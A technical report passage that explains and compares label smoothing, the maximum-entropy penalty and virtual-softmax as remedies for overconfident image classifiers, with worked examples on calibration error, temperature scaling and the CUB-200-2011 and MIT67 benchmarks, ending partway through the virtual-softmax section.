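# Label smoothing, maximum-entropy penalties and virtual-softmax as regularisers for overconfident classifiers

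## Overconfidence, its measurement and the two benchmarks

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes and gives each class a probability. The classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% probability should be correct. Neural networks are often miscalibrated. A network is overconfident if its average probability for the classes it picks is higher than the share of its picks that are right, and underconfident if that average is lower.

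Three changes to the training loss (the number that training tries to reduce) recur in research on overconfident classifiers. Label smoothing trains the network on softened labels. The maximum-entropy penalty raises the loss when nearly all the probability is on one class. Virtual-softmax adds an extra class during training to force the real classes further apart. These methods serve as baselines because they change only the computation at the network's output and need no second network or extra data, so a more elaborate method should at least outperform them. *Regularizing Class-wise Predictions via Self-knowledge Distillation* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2020) uses all three as baselines.

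### From logits to a loss with no bottom

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, so that with K classes and logits z_1 to z_K the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

A network with three classes, sparrow, wren and gull, might give a photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples are invented.) The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts sparrow, and its confidence, the probability of the class it predicts, is 0.665.

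Training compares these probabilities with a one-hot label, which puts 1 on the labelled class and 0 on all the others. The plain cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the labelled class. The loss is 0.41 if the bird is a sparrow, 1.41 if it is a wren and 2.41 if it is a gull. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all training images.

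The trouble shows up when the same loss is rewritten in terms of gaps between logits. For a labelled class y,

loss = ln[1 + Σ exp(−(z_y − z_k))], with the sum over every class k other than y.

Each term in the sum shrinks as the labelled class pulls further ahead of class k, but no term ever reaches zero. The loss is therefore always positive, and no finite set of logits attains the minimum. Suppose the bird is a sparrow and the network multiplies its logits by five, to 10, 5 and 0. It predicts the same class and has learned nothing new about birds, but its loss falls from 0.41 to 0.007. Doubling these logits would lower the loss further.

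Multiplying all the logits by a large number increases the loss on a misclassified image, because it widens the lead of a wrong class. A few mistakes in the training set therefore limit how far scaling up the logits can reduce the loss. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove this in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* for the average loss over any set of labelled examples. A single finite factor minimises the loss if the classifier gets at least one example wrong, whereas the loss keeps falling as the factor grows if it gets them all right. Large networks can fit their training sets almost perfectly, leaving few or no mistakes to limit the scaling.

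Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, offered this as an explanation for the overconfidence they measured, and observed it during training. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its cross-entropy on test images rose even though its error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, because its confidence became less accurate as its classification improved. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, partly limits the size of the logits, and Guo and colleagues found that adding more of it kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. Overfitting may not fully explain overconfidence, though. Mattei and Loureiro point to theoretical results on logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, in which calibration does not steadily worsen as parameters are added.

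### Entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

Confidence looks at one class only. Entropy describes how spread out the whole set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when every class has the same share.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, a, lies from another, b: KL(a‖b) = Σ a_k ln(a_k / b_k). It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and swapping a and b changes the answer. Both directions matter here, with the network's prediction p on one side and the uniform distribution u, which gives every class 1/K, on the other. Written out, they are

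KL(p‖u) = ln K − H(p)

KL(u‖p) = −ln K − (1/K) Σ ln p_k

KL(p‖u) is entropy turned upside down, and it can never exceed ln K. KL(u‖p) has no ceiling, because a single class with a probability close to zero is enough to make it huge. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, tie the maximum-entropy penalty to KL(p‖u) and label smoothing to KL(u‖p). The sparrow example shows how differently the two behave as the logits grow:

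| Logits | Confidence | Loss if sparrow | Loss if wren | Entropy | KL(p‖u) | KL(u‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 1.408 | 0.832 | 0.266 | 0.309 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.143 | 2.143 | 0.441 | 0.658 | 1.044 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.041 | 1.058 | 3.908 |

In the last row, KL(p‖u) is close to its maximum of 1.099, while KL(u‖p) is still rising. The wren column shows the loss from a confident mistake.

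### Top-1 error, top-5 error and ECE

Top-1 error is the percentage of test images for which the labelled class does not have the highest probability. Top-5 error is the percentage for which the labelled class is not among the five with the highest probabilities. Both depend only on the order of the probabilities, not their size, so all three rows of the table above would score the same.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8, and finds the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

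In an example with ten predictions, four have confidences of 0.99, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.92, and two of those are right. Another three have confidences of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, and two are right. The last three have confidences of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and all are right.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Absolute gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
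| 0.6–0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.18 + 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.34, or 34%, and the top-1 error is 30%. This classifier is badly overconfident when its confidence is high and badly underconfident when its confidence is low. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) warns in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that this combination is possible. The classifier's average confidence over all ten predictions is 0.74, close to its accuracy of 0.70, so the averages alone make it look almost well calibrated.

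Because ECE uses absolute gaps, it does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. A classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90 and gets 60% right has an ECE of 0.30, and so does one that gives every prediction 0.60 and gets 90% right. A user who trusts the first will meet more errors than expected, while a user of the second will only double-check too often. A penalty that lowers confidence too far will raise ECE, so a high ECE alone does not show whether the penalty was too weak or too strong.

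ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. With one bin instead of three, the ECE of the ten predictions drops from 0.34 to 0.04, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, name this dependence as a major limitation, along with sensitivity to small test sets. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and Yun and colleagues 20, so small differences between their figures are not very informative. ECE is also easy to game. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence, which gives an ECE of zero but doesn't help distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

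### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the remedy for overconfidence that takes the least computation, and it leaves the training loss unchanged. It divides all the logits of a trained network by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 5, the logits 10, 5 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.993 to 0.665. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities of an underconfident network.

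Dividing the logits by a positive number does not change their order, so the predicted class for each image, the top-1 error and the top-5 error all stay the same.

To choose T, one minimises plain cross-entropy on labelled images that the network did not train on. The same loss caused the overconfidence during training, but it can correct it here because the network gets some of the held-out images wrong. Each confident mistake adds heavily to the loss, so the best T is positive and finite. With only one number to fit, there is also little room for overfitting. Mattei and Loureiro note that if the held-out set is so small that the network gets all of it right, the best T is zero and the procedure makes overconfidence worse. This is not a concern on benchmarks where networks get a third or more of the images wrong.

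Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut ECE from 9.19% to 1.85% on photographs of birds. A single temperature cannot fix all miscalibration, however. In the ten-prediction example, a higher T would help the overconfident bin but hurt the underconfident one.

Temperature scaling is a demanding baseline for the three training-time methods because it takes very little computation and cannot reduce accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues even conclude that calibration methods applied during training are unnecessary if one corrects the probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling also makes comparisons between models fairer. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), differences in general confidence level can hide other calibration trends between models, and temperature scaling removes those differences.

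### How the diagnosis has aged

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held for the larger networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a small five-layer network from the 1990s had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence far above its accuracy. Most work on confidence penalties for image classifiers starts from this result.

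Overconfidence is no longer a problem in every network. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer architectures on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and found them systematically underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, had a top-1 error of 13.8% (converted from accuracy) and an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6%. A penalty that lowers confidence is unsuitable for such a network. The comparison by Yun and colleagues uses ResNet and DenseNet, two older families of network in which overconfidence is still the problem.

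### CUB-200-2011 and MIT67

CUB-200-2011 is a collection of bird photographs from Flickr. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe 11,788 images of 200 species, with about 60 images for most species. The standard split, as listed in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, has 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images, or about 30 and 29 per species. Guo and colleagues divided the test set in half to fit the temperature on 2,897 images and measure ECE on the other 2,897.

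MIT67 covers 67 kinds of indoor scene, including bakeries, bowling alleys and prison cells. Quattoni and Torralba, in *Recognizing Indoor Scenes*, collected 15,620 images but used only 80 per class for training and 20 per class for testing. The dataset's description, which survives in a copy at Academic Torrents' *CVPR Indoor Scene Recognition*, gives the same split. The split uses 5,360 training and 1,340 test images (calculated here), less than half of the collection.

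The two benchmarks are hard for different reasons. Many of the birds look alike, and Wah and colleagues write that some pairs of species are "nearly visually indistinguishable, even for expert bird watchers". In MIT67 the difficulty lies more in the variation within each class. When Quattoni and Torralba averaged the images of each category pixel by pixel, most categories produced a uniform blur, because one bookstore or living room has so little in common with the next. They contrast corridors, which share a layout, with bookstores, which people recognise by the objects in them. The difference between the benchmarks is one of degree, since photographs of a single bird species also vary a good deal. Wah and colleagues stress that the bird may be flying, swimming or half hidden behind a branch.

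Papers tend to call both CUB and MIT67 "fine-grained" classification benchmarks. Yun and colleagues define the term by two features, visually similar classes and few training images per class. MIT67 clearly has few images per class, but it is less clear that its classes, such as casino and laundromat, look similar. A result on CUB therefore may not hold on MIT67.

Small differences in error are hard to interpret on test sets of this size. At a top-1 error of around 40%, the standard error from the choice of test images alone is about 0.6 percentage points on CUB and 1.3 on MIT67 (calculated here). Two methods tested on the same images share part of that noise, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than these standard errors imply. Still, a gap of half a point on MIT67 is only about 7 images.

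### From scratch or fine-tuned

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the benchmark's five or six thousand training images. Yun and colleagues trained all their networks this way, and with plain cross-entropy their 18-layer ResNet misclassified 46.00% of the CUB test images. A fine-tuned network, such as Guo and colleagues' bird classifier, starts with weights learned on a larger collection, usually ImageNet, and training on the benchmark only adapts them. Error rates from the two settings should not be ranked together, because much of the difference comes from the starting weights.

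A network's initial weights also affect its calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight classification tasks, which did not include CUB or MIT67. They compared random initial weights with weights from foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data. The fine-tuned classifiers were consistently better calibrated, whichever calibration method the researchers used. A penalty on confidence may therefore have less overconfidence to correct in a fine-tuned network than in one trained from scratch.

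Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CUB may already have seen some of the test photographs. That would make its error rate look better than it would on unseen photographs, and probably its calibration too.

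## What label smoothing and the maximum-entropy penalty penalise

Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can keep lowering plain cross-entropy by making its logits larger. Label smoothing and the maximum-entropy penalty each add a term that penalises confidence, so the loss reaches its minimum at finite logits. The two terms penalise different classes and grow at different rates. Their strengths, ε for label smoothing and β for the maximum-entropy penalty, are also not on a common scale, which matters when comparing the methods at one setting of each.

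### Label smoothing

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced label smoothing as one of several improvements to an image classifier called Inception. The labelled class y gives up a share ε of its weight, and all K classes, including y itself, divide that share equally. The one-hot label becomes the target

q_k = 1 − ε + ε/K for the labelled class, and q_k = ε/K for every other class

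With ε = 0.1, the target for a CUB photograph is 0.9005 for the labelled species and 0.0005 for each of the other 199. For an MIT67 photograph, the corresponding values are 0.9015 and 0.0015 (calculated here). Replacing each label, with probability ε, with a class drawn at random from the full list would give the same targets on average. The smoothed loss therefore equals the average plain cross-entropy over many such replacements.

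That loss is −Σ q_k ln p_k. To find what it penalises, write ln p_k as z_k − L, where L = ln Σ exp(z_j) is the same number for every class. The q_k add up to 1, so

loss = L − Σ q_k z_k = L − (1 − ε) z_y − ε z̄

where z̄ is the mean of all the logits. Plain cross-entropy is L − z_y. Taking it out leaves

label-smoothing loss = −ln p_y + ε (z_y − z̄)

Label smoothing is therefore plain cross-entropy plus ε times the amount by which the labelled class's logit exceeds the mean logit. Peters and Martins (2021) proved a more general version in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* while working on translation, and believed the simple expression was new. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the simple expression for image classifiers in *MaxSup*.

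The penalty rises linearly with the labelled logit, while the reduction in cross-entropy from further confidence shrinks exponentially, so at some point raising the logit further increases the total loss. The penalty can also be negative. If the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0 for sparrow, wren and gull shows a gull, the labelled logit is 1 below the mean, and with ε = 0.1 the penalty lowers the loss by 0.1. The total loss stays above zero because plain cross-entropy is large in these cases.

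Training uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. For plain cross-entropy the gradient is p_k − 1 for the labelled class and p_k for the others. Label smoothing adds ε(1 − 1/K) for the labelled class and −ε/K for each of the others. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so these added terms push the labelled logit down and all the others up. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that the added terms depend only on the target, not on the prediction p. Label smoothing therefore gives the same push to an image that the network already classifies with near certainty as to one that it gets wrong.

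On ImageNet, with ε = 0.1, Szegedy and colleagues saw top-1 error fall from 23.1% to 22.8% and top-5 error from 6.3% to 6.1%. The gain was small, but it required almost no extra computation. Xia and colleagues remark that label smoothing is now so common on ImageNet that some papers use it without mentioning it. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) still fixes ε at 0.1.

### The maximum-entropy penalty

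In their section on label smoothing, Szegedy and colleagues named negative entropy as another way to measure how far a prediction is from uniform, and added that they had not tried it. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, did. They took the idea from reinforcement learning, where researchers reward entropy to stop a system from settling too early on one action. Their loss is

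loss = −ln p_y − β H(p)

The more spread out the prediction, the larger the discount. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the logit of class i is

∂H/∂z_i = p_i (−ln p_i − H)

Here −ln p_i is large for an improbable class and small for a probable one, and H is its average over the prediction. The gradient is easier to read in logits. Let m be the average of the logits weighted by their probabilities, m = Σ p_k z_k. Then −ln p_i = L − z_i and H = L − m, so the bracket is m − z_i, and the penalty adds

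β p_i (z_i − m)

to the gradient of the loss. Training lowers every logit above m and raises every logit below it. The predicted class has the highest logit, so its logit goes down unless all the logits are equal. The factor p_i means that the penalty hardly touches a class with almost no probability. It also fades when the network is nearly certain, because m then almost coincides with the top logit.

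The sparrow example from the previous section, with sparrow as the label, shows the consequences as the logits grow (all figures calculated here):

| Logits | Plain cross-entropy | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | Entropy penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.408 | 0.508 | 0.324 | −0.425 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.143 | 0.343 | 0.099 | −0.298 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.003 | −0.034 |

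The negative losses are harmless because adding the constant β ln K would make them positive without affecting training. The important feature is how the loss changes down each column. With label smoothing, the loss falls and then rises. With the maximum-entropy penalty, it keeps falling at β = 0.1, much as it does under plain cross-entropy, but rises from the first row on at β = 1.

### Two directions of KL divergence

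Szegedy and colleagues also split the smoothed loss into (1 − ε) times the plain cross-entropy plus ε times the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution u and the prediction p. This second cross-entropy equals KL(u‖p) + ln K. Dividing the loss by 1 − ε and dropping constants gives the label-smoothing loss below. The maximum-entropy loss follows from the identity KL(p‖u) = ln K − H(p).

label smoothing: −ln p_y + [ε/(1 − ε)] KL(u‖p)

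maximum-entropy penalty: −ln p_y + β KL(p‖u)

KL(u‖p), as *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) describes it, averages over the uniform distribution, so it weights every class equally. KL(p‖u) averages over the prediction, so it weights each class by its predicted probability.

Both KL terms need a plus sign in the loss. Pereyra and colleagues, who connected the two methods, printed the label-smoothing term with a minus sign and no weight. Taken literally, their formula would reward a network for moving away from the uniform distribution, and the loss would have no minimum because KL(u‖p) has no upper bound. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, call the earlier notation imprecise and print both terms with a plus sign.

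The 2017 paper also describes a variant that applies the penalty only when entropy falls below a threshold Γ. Pereyra and colleagues wanted the penalty to be weak early in training, when fast learning matters, and strong near the end, when overfitting sets in. The printed loss seems to have the same sign error. It subtracts β max(0, Γ − H), which would reward low entropy, so the intended loss must add this term. In their first trials the threshold sped up training, but for most experiments they did about as well without it and kept the simpler loss.

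### Which class each penalty pushes down

Label smoothing acts on the labelled class even when the network predicts another, while the entropy penalty ignores the label and acts on the predicted class. These are the same class only when the network classifies the image correctly. The next table uses the logits 10, 5 and 0, so the network predicts sparrow with a confidence of 0.993. A positive number means that training raises the logit, and a negative number means that training lowers it (all figures calculated here).

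| Label | Source of the push | Sparrow | Wren | Gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Plain cross-entropy | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.00005 |
| Sparrow | Added by label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | −0.067 | +0.033 | +0.033 |
| Sparrow | Added by entropy penalty, β = 1 | −0.034 | +0.033 | +0.0004 |
| Wren | Plain cross-entropy | −0.993 | +0.993 | −0.00005 |
| Wren | Added by label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | +0.033 | −0.067 | +0.033 |
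| Wren | Added by entropy penalty, β = 1 | −0.034 | +0.033 | +0.0004 |

When the label is sparrow, both penalties outweigh the small remaining pull of cross-entropy and lower the confidence. When the label is wren, label smoothing lowers the correct class's logit and raises that of the confident mistake. The entropy penalty does the opposite, which happens to help. Zhou and colleagues split label smoothing into a helpful and a harmful term based on this behaviour. On the misclassified wren, however, plain cross-entropy pushes in the right direction with a force of 0.993, about fifteen times the contribution of label smoothing.

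The gull column shows another difference, which does not depend on mistakes. Label smoothing raises the wren and gull logits by the same amount. The entropy penalty raises the wren logit about 74 times as much as the gull logit, because wren already has more of the probability. For a photograph of a sparrow in CUB, label smoothing raises the albatross logit as much as the logit for another sparrow that an expert might confuse with it, while the entropy penalty mostly moves probability to the similar sparrow.

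Neither penalty can correct an underconfident network. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) notes that label smoothing in language models penalises overconfidence by mixing in the uniform distribution, but has no specific benefit for underconfidence. The same is true of the entropy penalty, which lowers the loss most when the prediction is uniform.

### The ideal training prediction

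To see how much confidence each loss leaves, suppose a network can give each training image any prediction at all, and training finds the one with the lowest loss.

For label smoothing the answer is the target itself, because the cross-entropy between q and p is lowest when p = q. The ideal top probability is 1 − ε + ε/K. The gap between the labelled logit and any other is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

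g = ln[(1 − ε + ε/K) / (ε/K)] = ln[1 + K(1 − ε)/ε]

At ε = 0.1 the gap is 7.50 for the 200 classes of CUB and 6.40 for the 67 of MIT67, and the top probability is about 0.90 on both (calculated here). Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) likewise say in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing encourages a constant gap between the correct logit and all the others, with a size that depends on the smoothing weight. Their plots of trained networks' features just before the last layer show signs of this. With label smoothing, training images of one class formed much tighter clusters than without it, at roughly equal distances from the other classes.

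The entropy penalty takes one more step. At the minimum the wrong classes share the leftover probability equally, since that gives the most entropy. Call the labelled class's probability p and its lead over the others g. The wrong classes have a total probability of 1 − p and sit g below the labelled logit, so z_y − m = (1 − p)g. The gradient for the labelled logit is then

−(1 − p) + β p (1 − p) g

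which is zero when

g = 1/(βp)

The softmax gives a second equation, g = ln[(K − 1)p/(1 − p)], and for each β and K only one value of p satisfies both equations. The table lists the ideal top probability for several settings, including ten classes for comparison with the small benchmarks below (all figures calculated for this report).

| Setting | K = 10 | K = 67 (MIT67) | K = 200 (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
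| ε = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ε = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

ε is easy to interpret. The network ends up with about 1 − ε on the labelled class, whatever the number of classes. β has a far steeper effect on benchmarks with many classes, and the effect depends on how many there are. With 200 classes, going from β = 0.1 to β = 0.2 takes the ideal confidence from 0.99 to 0.77, while the same step in ε takes it from 0.90 to 0.80. At β = 1 the labelled class keeps less than a quarter of the probability on CUB and nearly half of it on a ten-class problem. More classes raise the maximum entropy, ln K, so there is a larger discount to collect by spreading probability out.

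The depth of the minimum matters as well as its position. At β = 0.1 and K = 200, the loss at the ideal prediction is only 0.0009 lower than the loss with infinitely large logits, which gives little practical incentive to stop increasing them. At β = 1 the difference is about 3.1. Label smoothing gives a firm incentive at ε = 0.1. Widening the logit gap from the ideal 7.5 to 20 adds about 1.1 to the loss (all figures calculated here). Carrying the familiar 0.1 over from ε to β therefore gives a penalty that does next to nothing on well-fitted images, while setting β = 1 gives a drastic one.

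None of these ideals by itself lowers accuracy on the training images. Even at β = 1 with 200 classes, the labelled class is about 63 times as probable as any other (calculated here). Real networks fall short of the ideal because all images share the same weights, weight decay limits the logits and training ends after a fixed number of steps. The calculation doesn't show what happens on test images, but it suggests a risk of underconfidence. The ResNet that Yun and colleagues trained from scratch was right on 54% of CUB test images, so confidence of around 0.24 would be far too low for such a network.

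This dependence on K is more extreme in language models, which choose each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary that works like a very long list of classes. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) added an entropy reward during reinforcement learning with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. A weight of 0.01 cut accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle by 30 percentage points even with the shortest answers allowed, whereas weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 helped in that setting. They attribute the drop to the reward shifting a little probability to each of a vast number of senseless tokens, which adds up. Their method restricts the reward to plausible tokens and rescales it by the logarithm of the number of options. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similarly narrow range of workable weights, with entropy exploding at 0.005 but not at 0.001.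 These systems have no label to pull each prediction back, and one bad token can spoil a long answer, so the numbers do not carry over to image classifiers, though the weight probably still needs to be reset when the number of classes changes.

### The 2017 experiments

Pereyra and colleagues compared the two penalties on six tasks, two of them in image classification. They searched a grid of values for ε and β for each task. The table shows test results for five of the tasks and the best settings. Lower is better except for BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one.

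| Task | Measure | Without either penalty | Label smoothing | Entropy penalty | Best ε | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Top-1 error (%) | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Top-1 error (%) | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Penn Treebank, next-word prediction | Perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| WMT'14, English to German | BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
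| TIMIT, speech recognition | Phoneme error (%) | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

All the networks without either penalty used dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. The penalties replaced dropout on MNIST and supplemented it on the other four tasks.

The image results are weak evidence. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the entropy penalty's advantage over dropout is 11 images (calculated here), and Pereyra and colleagues report a margin of ±0.06 points on each of the three error rates. On CIFAR-10 the best network beat the dropout baseline by 0.27 points, about one standard error for a test set of 10,000 (calculated here). The CIFAR-10 networks were also trained without data augmentation, the routine practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. With augmentation, neither the entropy penalty nor the other regularisers they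 tried, including dropout, improved accuracy.

The evidence for the entropy penalty was stronger in language modelling. It cut perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, by 3.7 points, about twice the gain from label smoothing. The random mislabelling that label smoothing averages over did worse than smoothing, with a perplexity of 77.7. In speech recognition, label smoothing did better than the entropy penalty. On the sixth task, transcribing readings from the Wall Street Journal, uniform label smoothing reduced word errors from 14.2% to 11.3%, while the entropy penalty reduced them to 12.7%. Both methods required masking outputs that never occur as labels, such as the start-of-sentence token, because the penalties would otherwise have given those outputs probability too.

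The best β varied 25-fold across the five tasks, from 0.1 to 2.5, while the best ε was 0.1 on four tasks and 0.2 on the fifth. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the variation in β, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each and their best values differ by a factor of ten. The largest values were also on the tasks with large vocabularies, even though a given β flattens the ideal prediction most there. A flatter prediction may be better on those tasks, because many different words can follow the same sentence opening. Whatever the reason, a value of β that worked on one benchmark is a poor guide to the best value on another.

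Pereyra and colleagues chose β to improve accuracy and similar scores, and did not report ECE. On MNIST, with ten classes and β = 1, the ideal training confidence is 0.48 (calculated here), but their network classified 98.8% of test images correctly. If its test confidence was anywhere near 0.48, the network was severely underconfident despite its high accuracy. Researchers later applied the same penalty while fine-tuning networks on CUB-200-2011, again mainly to improve accuracy.

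### A family that contains both penalties

Meister and colleagues asked whether label smoothing owes its success to its particular formula. They built a family of penalties with a dial, α, that runs from 0 to 1. For each α, one mixes the uniform distribution and the prediction, with weight 1 − α on the uniform distribution and α on the prediction, and measures how much the entropy of the mixture exceeds the weighted average of the two separate entropies:

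J_α = [H((1 − α)u + αp) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(p)] / [α(1 − α)]

As α approaches 0 this becomes KL(p‖u), the entropy penalty, and as α approaches 1 it becomes KL(u‖p), label smoothing. Values of α between 0 and 1 give penalties that nobody had tried for this purpose.

They then trained translation systems with many combinations of α and β. On a German-to-English collection of talks, the system without a penalty scored 35.7 BLEU and the usual label smoothing at ε = 0.1 scored 36.9. With tuned weights, label smoothing scored 37.2, and the entropy penalty and the best intermediate penalty both scored 37.5. On a larger German-to-English collection, tuned label smoothing scored 31.7 and the entropy penalty 31.6. The formula mattered less than the weight, and part of label smoothing's apparent edge in the 2017 translation experiment may be due to testing only three values of β there.

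The average entropy of the trained system's predictions was a better guide to its BLEU score than α was. Across the whole family, BLEU rose with entropy up to a point and then fell. Meister and colleagues therefore suggest tuning a system towards a chosen level of entropy. This is sensible advice for image classifiers too, because confidence on CUB changes steeply with β.

In translation, they found that a wider range of weights gave near-best scores for the entropy penalty than for label smoothing, so they call the entropy penalty easier to tune. This can still be consistent with that steep response, because BLEU depends on the words a system chooses and not on the probabilities it gave them. A classifier's top-1 error has the same limitation, so a range of β that leaves error unchanged can still include very different levels of confidence.

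Meister and colleagues also prove that label smoothing rules out sparse predictions, in which some classes have a probability of exactly zero. Its penalty, KL(u‖p), goes to infinity as any class's probability goes to zero. For every other member of the family, the penalty stays finite because p ln p goes to zero along with p. Most words cannot come next at a given point in a text, so they regard this restriction as a flaw and recommend the entropy penalty instead. In trained systems with matching entropy, label smoothing left 38% of the vocabulary with a probability below e^−10, or about 0.00005, and the entropy penalty left 54%.

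A softmax never produces an exact zero, so the theorem describes only a tendency in the classifiers tested on CUB and MIT67, because label smoothing heavily penalises giving any class a probability near zero. Liu and colleagues' margin-based version relaxes this by penalising only logit gaps above a chosen size.

Peters and Martins showed that the conflict with sparse predictions comes from the KL formula, not from softened labels. They replaced the softmax with entmax, which can output exact zeros, and paired it with a matching loss that stays finite when it does. Mixing the one-hot label with the uniform distribution then causes no difficulty, and the penalty is still ε(z_y − z̄). In a test of predicting pronunciations from spellings in 15 languages, smoothing lowered the word error rate from 18.1% to 15.6% with softmax, and from 15.3% to 14.2% with entmax.

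## What virtual-softmax penalises

Label smoothing and the maximum-entropy penalty depend only on the label and the network's probabilities. Virtual-softmax also depends on how closely an image's features align with its class. Chen, Deng and Shen (2018), in *Virtual Class Enhanced Discriminative Embedding Learning*, designed it to make features of the same class more alike, and tested its accuracy but not its calibration. It limits confidence only while the features of a class remain spread out.

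### A logit as two lengths and an angle

The earlier layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, its feature vector X. The last layer holds one vector W_k for each class k. To get the logit of class k, the network multiplies the matching entries of W_k and X and adds up the results. Geometrically, this is

z_k = ‖W_k‖ ‖X‖ cos θ_k

where ‖W_k‖ and ‖X‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, also called norms, and θ_k is the angle between them. If all the class vectors are equally long, the network predicts the class at the smallest angle to X.

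Making X longer multiplies every logit by the same factor, which raises confidence and lowers the plain cross-entropy loss on correctly classified images. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) uses this link between length and confidence. It adds a second classifier with fixed, symmetrically arranged class vectors and tunes their scale to correct overconfidence or underconfidence.

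### Why extra classes leave less room

Suppose the features have two dimensions and four class vectors of equal length point up, down, left and right. Each class then covers the quarter of the plane within 45° of its vector, and neighbouring classes share a border. An image is classified correctly anywhere in its class's quarter, although moving it further inside still lowers the plain cross-entropy loss.

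Adding four more classes, one halfway between each pair of neighbours, leaves each original class only 22.5° to either side, with a 45° wedge between it and the next original class. Chen and colleagues prove that in two dimensions, c evenly spaced class vectors of equal length give each class a region 360°/c wide. In more dimensions, an extra class adds a condition that an image must meet, so it can remove directions from a region but never add any. How many it removes depends on where its vector points.

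In a real network, we cannot place the extra classes between neighbouring classes in advance, because the class vectors start in random directions and keep moving during training.

### One virtual class, rebuilt for every image

Chen and colleagues therefore use a single extra class and rebuild its vector for each training image. For an image with features X and label y, the vector is

W_virtual = ‖W_y‖ X / ‖X‖

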